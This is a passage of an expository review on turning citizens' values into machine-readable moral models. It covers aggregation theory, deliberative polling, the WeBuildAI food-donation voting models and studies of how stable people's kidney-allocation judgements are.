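# Turning citizens' values into machine-readable moral models: methods and the evidence from pilots

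## What it means to model citizens' values

A machine-readable moral model is a structured record of what people value and how they trade those values off, which a computer can apply to a decision. The people might be the members of a charity, the residents of a region or a sample of a whole nation. The record might be a table of numbers, a written list of principles or a software agent that argues on one person's behalf. Public bodies build such models to learn what citizens would accept before they settle a policy. AI developers build them because somebody has to decide how AI systems behave on questions that divide people. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists early experiments with public input at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

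Modeling citizens' values mainly involves two steps, elicitation and aggregation. Elicitation gets people to express their values through choices, votes, interviews or discussion. Aggregation combines many people's answers into one result. Both steps lose information, so every moral model raises the question of faithfulness, meaning whether it still matches the people it describes.

### Values, preferences, rules and goals

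Suppose a woman is choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with a close friend. She would rather go to the small Greek place than the sports bar. This is a preference, a ranking of the available options. Her goal is to have dinner on Friday. She may also follow a rule, such as never booking anywhere with a television. The value underlying all of these is having a place where the two of them can talk intimately.

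*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. In the paper's example, someone choosing a restaurant might consider whether it is open and whether it allows intimacy. Both criteria affect the choice, but only intimacy counts as a value, because the person cares about it for its own sake, while the restaurant being open merely makes the dinner possible.

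The distinction matters when applying a model to new cases. If the Greek place and the sports bar both close, her preference between them is useless, but her wish for intimacy still helps to pick a third restaurant. Values are harder to observe than preferences, though. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes that a single behaviour may reflect several values at once. The Greek place may also be cheap and close to home, and an observer who sees only the booking cannot tell which consideration led her to choose it. Asking her directly avoids this problem, but her answer to a hypothetical question may not match what she does.

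Researchers do not agree on what a value is. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues describe values as abstract motivations, such as freedom and safety, that lie behind opinions and whose relative importance shifts with culture and with the decision at hand. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a single word such as "freedom" carries too little information to guide a system. Two people may both value honesty, but one may focus on the strength of the evidence and the other on how a listener could misunderstand her. Projects that claim to model values can therefore record quite different things.

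### From a question to a decision

Liscio and colleagues call this work value inference and divide it into three steps: identifying the values relevant to a context, estimating how each person prioritises them, and aggregating the results. A full project has six steps: choosing the question and the people, eliciting their values, representing them, aggregating them, applying the result, and checking it. A toy case in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) shows how these steps fit together.

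Four friends must decide whether to travel by private car or by car sharing. They agree that three values bear on the choice: power (control over where to go), tradition and safety. To elicit their views, one asks each friend to rate both ways of travelling on each value from 1 to 7, and to state how much each value matters. In a public process, Ovadya and colleagues call the question to be decided the remit and the people it concerns the constituent population. A representative subset of that population, usually drawn by lot, makes the decision.

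The representation is a small table of ratings plus a list of weights that add up to 1. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues call the combination a value system, and they keep its two parts separate because people can disagree about either. Two friends may care equally about safety and still differ over whether a private car is safe. The second friend rates the private car 6 on power, 3 on tradition and 3 on safety, and gives those values weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results gives the private car a score of 3.6. Car sharing, which he rates 2, 5 and 5 on the same values, scores 4.4, so it ranks higher in his model.

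Combining individual ratings into one group rating can hide disagreement. On power, the four friends rate the private car 7, 6, 2 and 1, and car sharing 1, 2, 6 and 7. Both options average 4, so the group appears indifferent between them even though every friend sees a large difference. The result also depends on the aggregation rule. The private car's safety ratings are 7, 3, 3 and 1, which average 3.5. Minimising the total distance from everyone's rating gives 3, while minimising the largest distance from any one person's rating gives 4. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues describe an earlier method by Lera-Leri and colleagues that makes this choice an adjustable setting, from utilitarian to egalitarian, but every setting still produces one value system for everybody.

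Their own method drops that goal. Each person also states how far they are willing to move, and a group forms only around ratings and weights that all its members can accept, so a divided population reaches several agreements. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise estimates separate value systems for different groups. This treats minorities better, but a town that can build only one bridge must still choose between the agreements.

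To apply the model, somebody has to act on it, and how much power the result carries varies widely. Ovadya and colleagues grade this power in levels. At the lowest level with any public role, the output informs an authority, which interprets it as it pleases. One level up, the output takes effect by default unless the authority amends or vetoes it through a procedure fixed beforehand. Above that, it is binding. At the next level, binding processes start automatically when a stated condition holds. At the highest, the democratic system itself governs when and how such processes run. The last step is to check the model and its results with the people again.

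A table of ratings and weights is only one form that a model can take. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) distinguishes models that give values numerical weights from models that merely put them in order. The difference is practical. The second friend's weights imply that one extra point of safety makes up for a loss of three points of power; a bare ranking with safety on top leaves the exchange rate open. The cases in the chapters that follow use five forms:

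- **Weights:** numbers from which software can calculate a score for each option.
- **Ranked principles:** written sentences in order of priority. A constitution, in the sense used for AI models, is a list of principles for training or instructing a model, and it may come without any order.
- **A graph:** short descriptions of values joined by arrows. In a moral graph, each arrow leads to the value that participants judged wiser in a given context.
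- **A slate of statements:** a short list chosen so that every sufficiently large group of like-minded people finds its view on it.
- **An agent:** an AI agent that argues or votes for one person on the basis of an interview or profile.

Agents postpone aggregation, since a hundred agents with a hundred opinions still need a voting rule.

### When majorities go round in a circle

The obvious rule is to let the majority decide each comparison. It can fail with as few as three voters and three options. Suppose three residents rank the possible uses of an empty plot:

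| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Park | Library | Housing |
| Resident 2 | Library | Housing | Park |
| Resident 3 | Housing | Park | Library |

Residents 1 and 3 prefer the park to the library, residents 1 and 2 prefer the library to housing, and residents 2 and 3 prefer housing to the park. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each resident's own ranking is consistent. So the winner depends on the order of voting. If the first vote is between the park and the library, the park wins but then loses to housing. If the first vote is between the library and housing, the library wins but then loses to the park.

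The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked a more general question: is there any rule at all that turns individual rankings into a collective one and behaves reasonably? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his requirements in their modern form. In plain words:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
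2. Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties and never with a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the result agrees.
4. There is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail.
5. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Familiar voting methods tend to break the fifth requirement. With four options, for example, the Borda count gives four points for first place, down to one for last. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, B wins by 11 to 10. If the first voter then moves B to last place, A wins by 10 to 9, although no voter has changed which of A and B they prefer. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but voters can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

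There are ways around Arrow's theorem, which does not imply that every vote ends in a cycle. One depends on what people's opinions actually are. If the options fall along a single line, such as cost, and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people always yields a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite on top. Another is to have people grade the options on a shared scale instead of only ranking them. Ordering the options by their median grade then satisfies versions of all five requirements.

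If people differ widely in what they take a grade to mean, however, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies. The economist Amartya Sen proved that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough to avoid the impossibility unless one can also compare those strengths between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The four friends' ratings from 1 to 7 escape Arrow's result only if one friend's 6 means roughly what another's does. Many moral models make a similar assumption, which could be wrong. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) store people's judgements in a matrix with a row for each person. They accept that a single decision requires an aggregation function, but do not endorse one.

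### Five tests of faithfulness

Every aggregation rule is open to criticism, so it is more useful to compare a particular model with particular people. Five tests do this, and a model can pass some and fail others.

*Recognition* means that the person accepts the record as theirs. It is the easiest test to run, because one only has to show people the record and ask. But people may accept a record that doesn't distinguish them from others. Almost anyone would accept one that credits them with caring about honesty, for example.

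*Prediction* means that the model forecasts choices by the person that its builders did not use to make it. Its accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. In a pairwise comparison, where a person chooses between two options, random guessing is right half the time on average. If 80 per cent of people choose the same option, a model that predicts that option for everybody is right 80 per cent of the time, even though it contains no information about any individual.

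*Stability* means that modeling the same person again later produces the same model. It limits how accurate predictions can be, since a model can hardly predict people's answers more reliably than they repeat them. If the two models differ, the person may have answered carelessly or may have reconsidered their views.

*Proportion* means that the aggregate still represents minorities. Average satisfaction doesn't show whether it does, because a model can suit nine people in ten very well and the tenth not at all. Fit therefore has to be measured for each group. The friends' averaged rating for power fits none of the four.

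*Carry-through* means that the system built on the model acts on that model. Even a perfect record of public values has no effect if the authority ignores it, or if an AI model trained on it behaves as before. Researchers often stop before this step. Klingefjord and colleagues, for example, split their problem into eliciting values, reconciling them and training a model, but concentrate on the first two.

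### What deliberation adds to a poll

Citizens often have no settled opinion for a model to represent faithfully, though all five tests presuppose one. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* attributes this to what social scientists call rational ignorance: one citizen's view hardly affects the outcome, so most people have little reason to study an issue or face its trade-offs, and an ordinary poll picks up their surface impressions.

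The political scientist James Fishkin devised Deliberative Polling in 1988 as a remedy. Organisers first poll a random sample, then send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts and politicians. The organisers then ask the original questions again to see whether people have changed their minds. *Considered Opinions*, on Deliberative Polling in Britain, says that an ordinary poll shows what the public thinks, while a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it had more information and thought more seriously.

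People's answers can change substantially after deliberation. In South Korea in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent, and agreement that the South should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 per cent. In Sofia in 2007, the share who wanted Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 per cent, while the share who thought that Roma neighbourhoods bred crime and disease affecting everyone rose from 60 to 69 per cent. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab selected these results from its own events, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the briefing materials. Not every change is an improvement. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines the concern that discussion moves people away from what they would conclude with unlimited information and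 thought, by making them more alike or more extreme, or by pulling them towards the views of the advantaged.

A moral model built from a poll represents a different group from one built from a deliberation, because participants who have spent a weekend on an issue no longer answer like people who did not take part. A model of the participants' considered views may predict other people's answers badly and still be the better guide to policy, but its builders ought to state which group it represents.

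The word "deliberative" can mislead, because many pilots that carry the label involve no conversation between citizens. Klingefjord and colleagues call their participants members of a deliberative process. In the steps they describe, each person talks to a chatbot and then judges short stories, written by the language model GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the stories borrow from deliberative democracy, since people vote after reading moral reasoning. That seems fair, but the reasoning comes from a language model, which they acknowledge may be biased, and participants who find it unconvincing cannot discuss it with other citizens.

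## A food charity's allocation rule built from pairwise choices

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and its volunteers drive each load to an organisation that can use it. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipients build a rule for choosing which organisation gets each donation. Each participant got a software model of their own judgement, and the models vote on every donation. Procaccia (2026), a co-author, calls the approach virtual democracy.

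### The forerunner: voting on trolley dilemmas

The method comes from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), a paper about self-driving cars. It used answers from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car about to kill somebody and asks which of two outcomes they prefer. These are versions of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about choosing who dies. The data held 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person, fewer than the few dozen that the paper suggests.

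The system describes each outcome by features such as the number of victims and their age, gender, health and species. It learns a weight for each feature from a person's choices, then adds up the weighted features to score any outcome, including ones the person never saw. The system averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters into one model of society, which it uses in place of their votes in an emergency.

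After the averaging, the voting rule hardly matters. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest score in the averaged model wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never harms an option for gaining support, as most familiar rules do. This makes the system fast, but the averaging has already settled the disagreement between voters. A minority with opposite weights can only shift the average a little.

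Critics object that popular answers to such dilemmas don't establish what a car ought to do. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that a decision can credibly reflect society's view without being ethical, and that leaving race and ethnicity out of the features is already an ethical choice. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to the change in the survey's purpose. Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind the website, described the survey as purely descriptive but also co-wrote the proposal to automate decisions with its data.

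Noothigattu and colleagues answer part of this in their paper. Ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles a machine could follow, so a designer needs some approximation, and society's opinion could serve as one. The vote is also a last resort, used only when every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law gives no answer. They also cite Conitzer and colleagues' argument that combining many people's views cancels out individuals' moral mistakes.

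The reply limits how often the vote decides anything, but it doesn't show that the vote is right when it does. Averaging removes only mistakes that differ from person to person, so a prejudice that most respondents share remains.

The same idea is easier and less risky to apply at a food charity. The decisions are routine, the participants know the work, and a bad decision means that a donation goes to the second-best pantry instead of the best one.

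### Who took part

On a busy day, each of the charity's dispatchers places more than 100 donations, often wherever is convenient. As a result, 20 per cent of the recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly, but this can mean longer drives for volunteers. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient neglects poorer neighbourhoods.

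Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants: all three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a married couple as one) and six donors. Everyone except the staff had answered an email from the charity. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who gave their education had at least a bachelor's degree. Fifteen completed every individual session over a year.

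Food recipients did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues thought recipients knew too little about the delivery process to judge its effects on others. Staff of pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. The models therefore reflect the views of the people who run the service, and clients' views only at second hand.

### From choices to weights

The researchers used factors that people around the charity had often mentioned as relevant in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. Each comparison showed the recipients' travel times from the donor, their numbers of clients, and the poverty rate, household income and access to fresh food in their clients' neighbourhoods. It also showed how long ago each recipient last received a donation, how many it had received in three months, and whether the current load was a common type of food.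 The researchers left out the type of organisation and its address because these might hint at the clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudice. That seems sensible, but it was an ethical choice made by the designers, of the same kind that critics of Moral Machine had noticed.

In a first session of an hour, each participant answered 40 to 50 randomly generated questions of the form "which of these two should get the donation?" Software then had to turn the answers into weights. The standard tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model or one of its relatives, as Flanigan and Si (2026) note in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. It gives every option a score $u$, and the probability that the person picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

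$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Two recipients with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring recipient a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95 per cent chance. Under the model, people therefore choose inconsistently, mostly when the scores are close. The model can also be applied to recipients that nobody has compared yet if the score is a weighted sum of the recipient's features, with the weights fitted to people's choices.

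Suppose a volunteer answers seven questions. In four of them the recipients differ only in poverty, by 10 percentage points, and she picks the poorer one three times. In the other three they differ only in travel time, by 10 minutes, and she picks the nearer one twice. The best weights are those that make her answers most probable. If $p$ is her chance of picking the poorer recipient, the probability of three such picks in four is proportional to $p^3(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 3/4$. The formula gives 3/4 when the lead is $\ln 3$, so 10 points of poverty have a weight of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. By the same reasoning, 10 minutes of travel have a weight of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

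Now she has to choose between a nearby recipient and one that is 10 points poorer but 20 minutes further away. The poorer one's lead is 1.10 − 2 × 0.69, or about −0.29. The model therefore gives her a 43 per cent chance of choosing the poorer one and predicts that she will pick the nearer one, although she never answered a question that set poverty against distance. The weights imply that 10 points of poverty are worth about 16 minutes of driving. Seven answers are far too few to make these results reliable. If she had picked the poorer recipient twice instead of three times, poverty would have no weight.

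Lee and colleagues used the closely related Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which the random part of a person's judgement follows a normal distribution. Under this model, the volunteer's weights would be 0.67 and 0.43, and the exchange rate would still be about 16 minutes. A version with the Bradley–Terry curve predicted answers less well, as did more flexible models, probably because each person had given too few answers to fit the flexible ones. The chosen model could not represent the views of several participants who favoured medium-sized organisations, because a single weight on size can only favour large ones or small ones.

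People may also answer the same pairwise question differently on another day, and Flanigan and Si show that questions about single cases can miss what a person wants from the overall pattern of decisions.

### Two models for each person

Participants could also write a rule by hand, and fifteen did. In a second session they gave points to each level of each factor, tried the result on three to five comparisons and adjusted it. Some changed their minds while writing the rule. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions so that the software could refit their models.

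In the third session, Lee and colleagues asked participants to choose between the two models. Each participant first answered 50 new comparisons. A researcher then showed both models as graphs, without revealing which was which, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten participants chose the fitted model and five chose the handwritten one.

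Individual scores are available for 14 of them. On average, the fitted models matched 83 per cent of the new answers and the handwritten ones 78 per cent. Some models did much worse. One volunteer's fitted model matched only 56 per cent, barely better than chance, while the handwritten one matched 80 per cent. Lee and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison because the sample is small and many people had built the fitted model last.

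A more serious gap is the lack of a baseline. Everyone answered the same 50 questions, so the researchers could have tested a model that predicts each person will choose the most popular answer to each question. Such a model might have done quite well, because all participants favoured areas with more poverty and poorer access to food.

Participants did not always choose the model that best predicted their answers. One shelter director chose his handwritten rule, which matched 76 per cent of his answers, over a fitted model that matched 90 per cent. He thought that policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices. A staff member chose her fitted model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. She had stressed income and poverty when she wrote her rule, but when she compared recipients, she thought of daily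 operations and stressed travel time. The format of the questions seems to have affected which values she stressed most.

Eight participants left before this stage, but the final rule still included votes from their fitted models. These models were about 82 per cent accurate on answers not used to fit them. They made up more than a third of the models in the vote, and no participant had accepted them as their own.

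### How the models vote

For each donation, every model ranks the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. In this version, last place earns no points, so with three recipients, first place earns two points.

Votes are weighted by role. All but one participant favoured this, and the shares they proposed averaged 46 per cent for staff, 24 for recipient organisations, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. Nearly everyone put donors last or joint last, including the donors themselves, whose involvement ends when the food leaves the building. The researchers split each group's share evenly among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 per cent of the vote and each of the six donors had less than 2 per cent.

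Suppose a shelter, a pantry and a youth club could all take a load of vegetables, and for simplicity that the models within each group agree:

| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | Pantry | Youth club |
| Recipients | 24 | Youth club | Pantry | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Youth club | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |

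The pantry scores 46 + 24 + 38 + 22 = 130 points, the shelter 92 + 11 = 103, and the youth club 48 + 19 = 67. The pantry wins because no group ranks it last. If only first choices counted, the shelter would win with 46 votes. WeBuildAI keeps the individual models separate until the vote, so the theorem about averaged models doesn't apply, and the voting rule can change the winner.

Something similar happened with the real models. The system shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients, and the list often included none of the groups' first choices. Seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

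The Borda count has an advantage when the votes are predictions. Procaccia presents a theorem showing that random errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to swap two recipients whose true scores are far enough apart. This helps when the model is right four times in five. It would not help if the errors were all in the same direction, for instance if the pairwise format had led everyone to focus too much on travel time.

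The dispatcher still makes the final decision, as nearly all participants wanted. One staff member gave the example of a recipient who loves peaches and bakes pies with them, a detail no database would record.

### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished rule on 1,760 donations that the charity had placed between March and August 2018 and compared the rule's choices with the dispatchers'.

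| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area (US dollars) | 42,255 | 40,275 |
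| Median distance (miles) | 6.15 | 5.5 |

Food can be spread evenly without a moral model. When Lee and colleagues drew recipients at random, the Gini index fell to 32. They attributed the old imbalance to habits, such as dispatchers remembering the organisations they had used recently, rather than to deliberate policy. The better evidence for the models is that the food went to poorer areas and also travelled less far. Neither the random draw nor the dispatchers' choices favoured poor areas.

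The shorter distance deserves some caution because the simulation excluded only recipients that were closed or did not take the type of food, while a real dispatcher must also find one that agrees to take the load and a volunteer who will drive it. The researchers also did not test a simpler alternative, such as one scoring rule written by the staff. The simulation therefore shows that the combined rule is better than the charity's old practice on these measures, but not that 23 voting models were necessary for that improvement.

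### Trust and understanding

In interviews, every participant said the charity's openness to different groups made the rule seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight came to see the charity more favourably, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. None had a background in programming, and participants felt they now better understood what an algorithm is. One volunteer who had doubted that software could help with such decisions ended up trusting it "wholeheartedly".

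The staff also learned from the models that some volunteers gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives, though the staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives. Staff members disagreed among themselves, for example over whether to favour mid-sized or large organisations.

Seeing other people's values did not always build trust. Staff models weighted travel time and the last donation much more heavily than any other factor. One volunteer, who cared most about food access, income and poverty, trusted the charity less after seeing those weights, though she still called the rule fair.

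All of this evidence comes from interviews with people who had worked with the researchers for months, and Lee and colleagues had no comparison group of people who had only heard about the rule. One donor said he found it fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, a reason that would not apply to a recipient who had never met them. Participants also reported their own understanding. Three could not think of an alternative to the Borda count, which makes their approval of it less informative.

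### Deployment

The researchers built their tool into the charity's management software and demonstrated it to participants on a laptop. They said the next step was a field deployment. That seems not to have happened in that form, since Procaccia still reported performance only on historical data in a spring 2026 lecture.

A simpler tool did go live. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, a feature of the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and other charities use. The feature grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, the first author of *WeBuildAI*. It removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the others, favouring those that are near the donor or have not had a donation recently. The description does not mention votes or models of individual people.

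The ranking also lacks measures of need. Food Rescue Hero wanted to include local food insecurity but left it out because the data has gaps in some of the areas its partners serve. The ranking therefore relies on distance and the time since the last donation, the two factors that the staff's models had weighted most. It doesn't use poverty, income or food access, which the disappointed volunteer had wanted to see in those models, so the live tool looks closer to the staff's values than to hers.

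It may still have helped. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that the quarter of sites with the fewest rescues have doubled their count since the launch. Ridge works for the platform and gives no comparison group. Sites with an unusually low count would probably have recovered somewhat anyway.

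## Kidney priorities: do people's answers stay the same?

The food charity's voting models, like most models built from pairwise choices, rest on the assumption that a person who picks one option today would pick it again next week. Researchers have tested this assumption hardest on the question of who should get a donated kidney. The stakes are much higher than with a food donation, but people are still choosing which of two candidates should receive one donation.

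### From survey answers to a tie-breaker

Some kidney patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs swap donors, so that each donor gives to the other pair's patient. Software looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets may tie. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. Two patients get a kidney either way, and which type B patient goes without depends on technical details of the software.

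*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used lay people's judgements to break such ties. The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age got 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, health habits such as drinking got 53 and 5, and general health got 44 and 9. The researchers kept only these three, dropping dependants, which came fourth with 18 and 5. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count. Because the question was open-ended, people who would have approved of counting dependants may not have thought of them.

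Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Everyone judged all 28 pairs. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94 per cent of the comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer won 6 per cent. Freedman and colleagues pooled the 8,092 answers and used the Bradley–Terry model to give each type of patient one score. Because the answers were pooled, a respondent who thinks age should not count has no separate vote in the result, as she would have had at the food charity.

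Participants had only compared one patient with another, so their answers could not show whether saving one young patient matters more than saving two old ones. Freedman and colleagues therefore made the software first find the largest possible number of transplants, then choose the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the scores as a tie-breaker. Both versions matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs. Without the scores, every type of patient had roughly the same chance of a match, but with them the top-ranked type was matched nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

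The size of the scores hardly mattered. The originals ran from 1 down to 0.003, but when the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 0.993 in the same order, the software matched nearly the same patients. An error in a score therefore does little harm here unless it changes the order of the patient types. That is unlikely with eight types this different, but a real exchange would have patients of every age, and many would differ only slightly. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights, partly because doctors, patients and donors had no say in them.

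### The same questions for two weeks

Each person in that survey answered only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had participants judge 60 pairs of patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs recurred in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the pairs. The first study had 19 participants with enough answers to analyse, and the second had 52.

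In the second study, three of the recurring pairs had an obvious answer, and people gave their own usual answer to these at least 99 per cent of the time. The other three were hard. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years; patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Participants chose A 53 per cent of the time. On average, each person gave their usual answer to this pair 86 per cent of the time, and results for the other two hard pairs were similar. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any recurring pair.

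This measure overstates how consistent people are, because the "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who flipped a coin at each of 20 presentations would score about 59 per cent on average, not 50. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would get about one in seven answers to such a pair wrong.

Haste does not seem to explain the changes. People took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair described above. The changes were not accidental selections either, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. The best predictor of a change was how close the two patients' scores were in the model fitted to that person's answers, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this is a problem for fitting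 such a model, because close calls carry the most information about a person's trade-offs.

They also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across all possible pairs. As a control, they simulated respondents who applied one fixed rule without ever wavering. The second study gave these averages for one type of model:

| Models compared | Agreement |
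|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |
| Simulated unwavering respondent, different sessions | 88.6% |

The third row shows that even perfectly consistent respondents produce models that disagree on 11 per cent of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. More than half of the apparent change within a person in the first row could therefore come from the fitting. People probably agree with themselves more than with strangers by a wider margin than the small gap between the first two rows suggests. The researchers fitted the models used to compare different people to all of each person's sessions, which makes those models more precise and raises their agreement.

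### Error or a change of mind

In a later, larger survey, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, again with 60 pairs in each. The patients differed in up to eight features, including child dependants, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. People changed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair.

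People answered more consistently on the easiest recurring pairs than on the harder ones. In the easiest pairs, the patients differed in all eight features, seven of which favoured the same patient. In some of the harder pairs, they differed in just four features, with two favouring each patient. The amount of information seems to affect consistency less than how much the features conflict.

People's fitted models also changed over time. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the models from those sessions agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and, separately, on the stability of their models. The two largest groups were the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures and the 147 in the more stable half on both. Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an error rate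 16 percentage points higher for the first group than for the second. In the first group, a model trained on one session also tended to become less accurate as the person answered more questions.

Many participants with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the one they cared about most. If they were tired and took a short cut, their early answers represent them better, but if they had worked out what they thought, their later answers do. Keswani and colleagues argue that a record of choices cannot show which happened, because both explanations fit the same choices. Whoever builds the model therefore has to ask people why they changed.

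The evidence on the unstable group is even less clear. Keswani and colleagues report that these people's feature weights shifted strongly over time, but the measure is a running total of changes between sessions, so it can never fall, and random answers would also raise it. The group also answered faster than participants whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable, which fits carelessness at least as well as moral reflection.

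### How people explain their choices

Several of the same researchers had already interviewed 20 members of the American public about their reasons, in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025). Each interviewee first discussed which features of a patient should count, then talked through three pairwise choices.

Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinion about a feature while discussing it. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant but, when comparing two patients, began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their choice. At least some of the instability in the surveys could therefore come from people still making up their minds. However, an interviewer who keeps asking for reasons may prompt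 changes that a survey would not.

The interviews also raise doubts about models that add up weighted features, the kind used at the food charity. Ten interviewees applied thresholds or otherwise treated a feature as more than a simple quantity. One said that losing a parent is an enormous harm whether it happens to one child or two, so she considered only whether a patient had any dependants. A weighted sum that includes the number of dependants as a feature cannot represent this, because it must add as much for the second child as for the first. Others made one feature depend on another, for example by counting dependants only if they were young. One compared the years of life to be gained first, and considered dependants only if the years were close.

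Many interviewees nevertheless said that assigning weights was the strategy closest to their own, although they could only rank the weights roughly. People may simplify differently when they describe a choice than when they make one. Keswani and colleagues show that weighted sums misdescribe how these people explain themselves. It is unclear from the interviews how much this reduces accuracy, because three choices per person are too few to compare models.

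### Priorities that single comparisons erase

Flanigan and Si identify another problem, which would remain even if everyone answered with perfect consistency. Their argument is mathematical, and its conclusions hold for people who behave as their model assumes.

They assume that a person judges a decision rule by several priorities at once, which they call internal pluralism. In deciding whom a runaway trolley should spare, somebody may want to save as many people as possible, protect family members and avoid placing most of the harm on one group. Each priority is a basis for ranking whole rules, meaning policies that cover every case that could arise. A pairwise question concerns a single case, so to answer it the person has to work out what each priority implies for that case.

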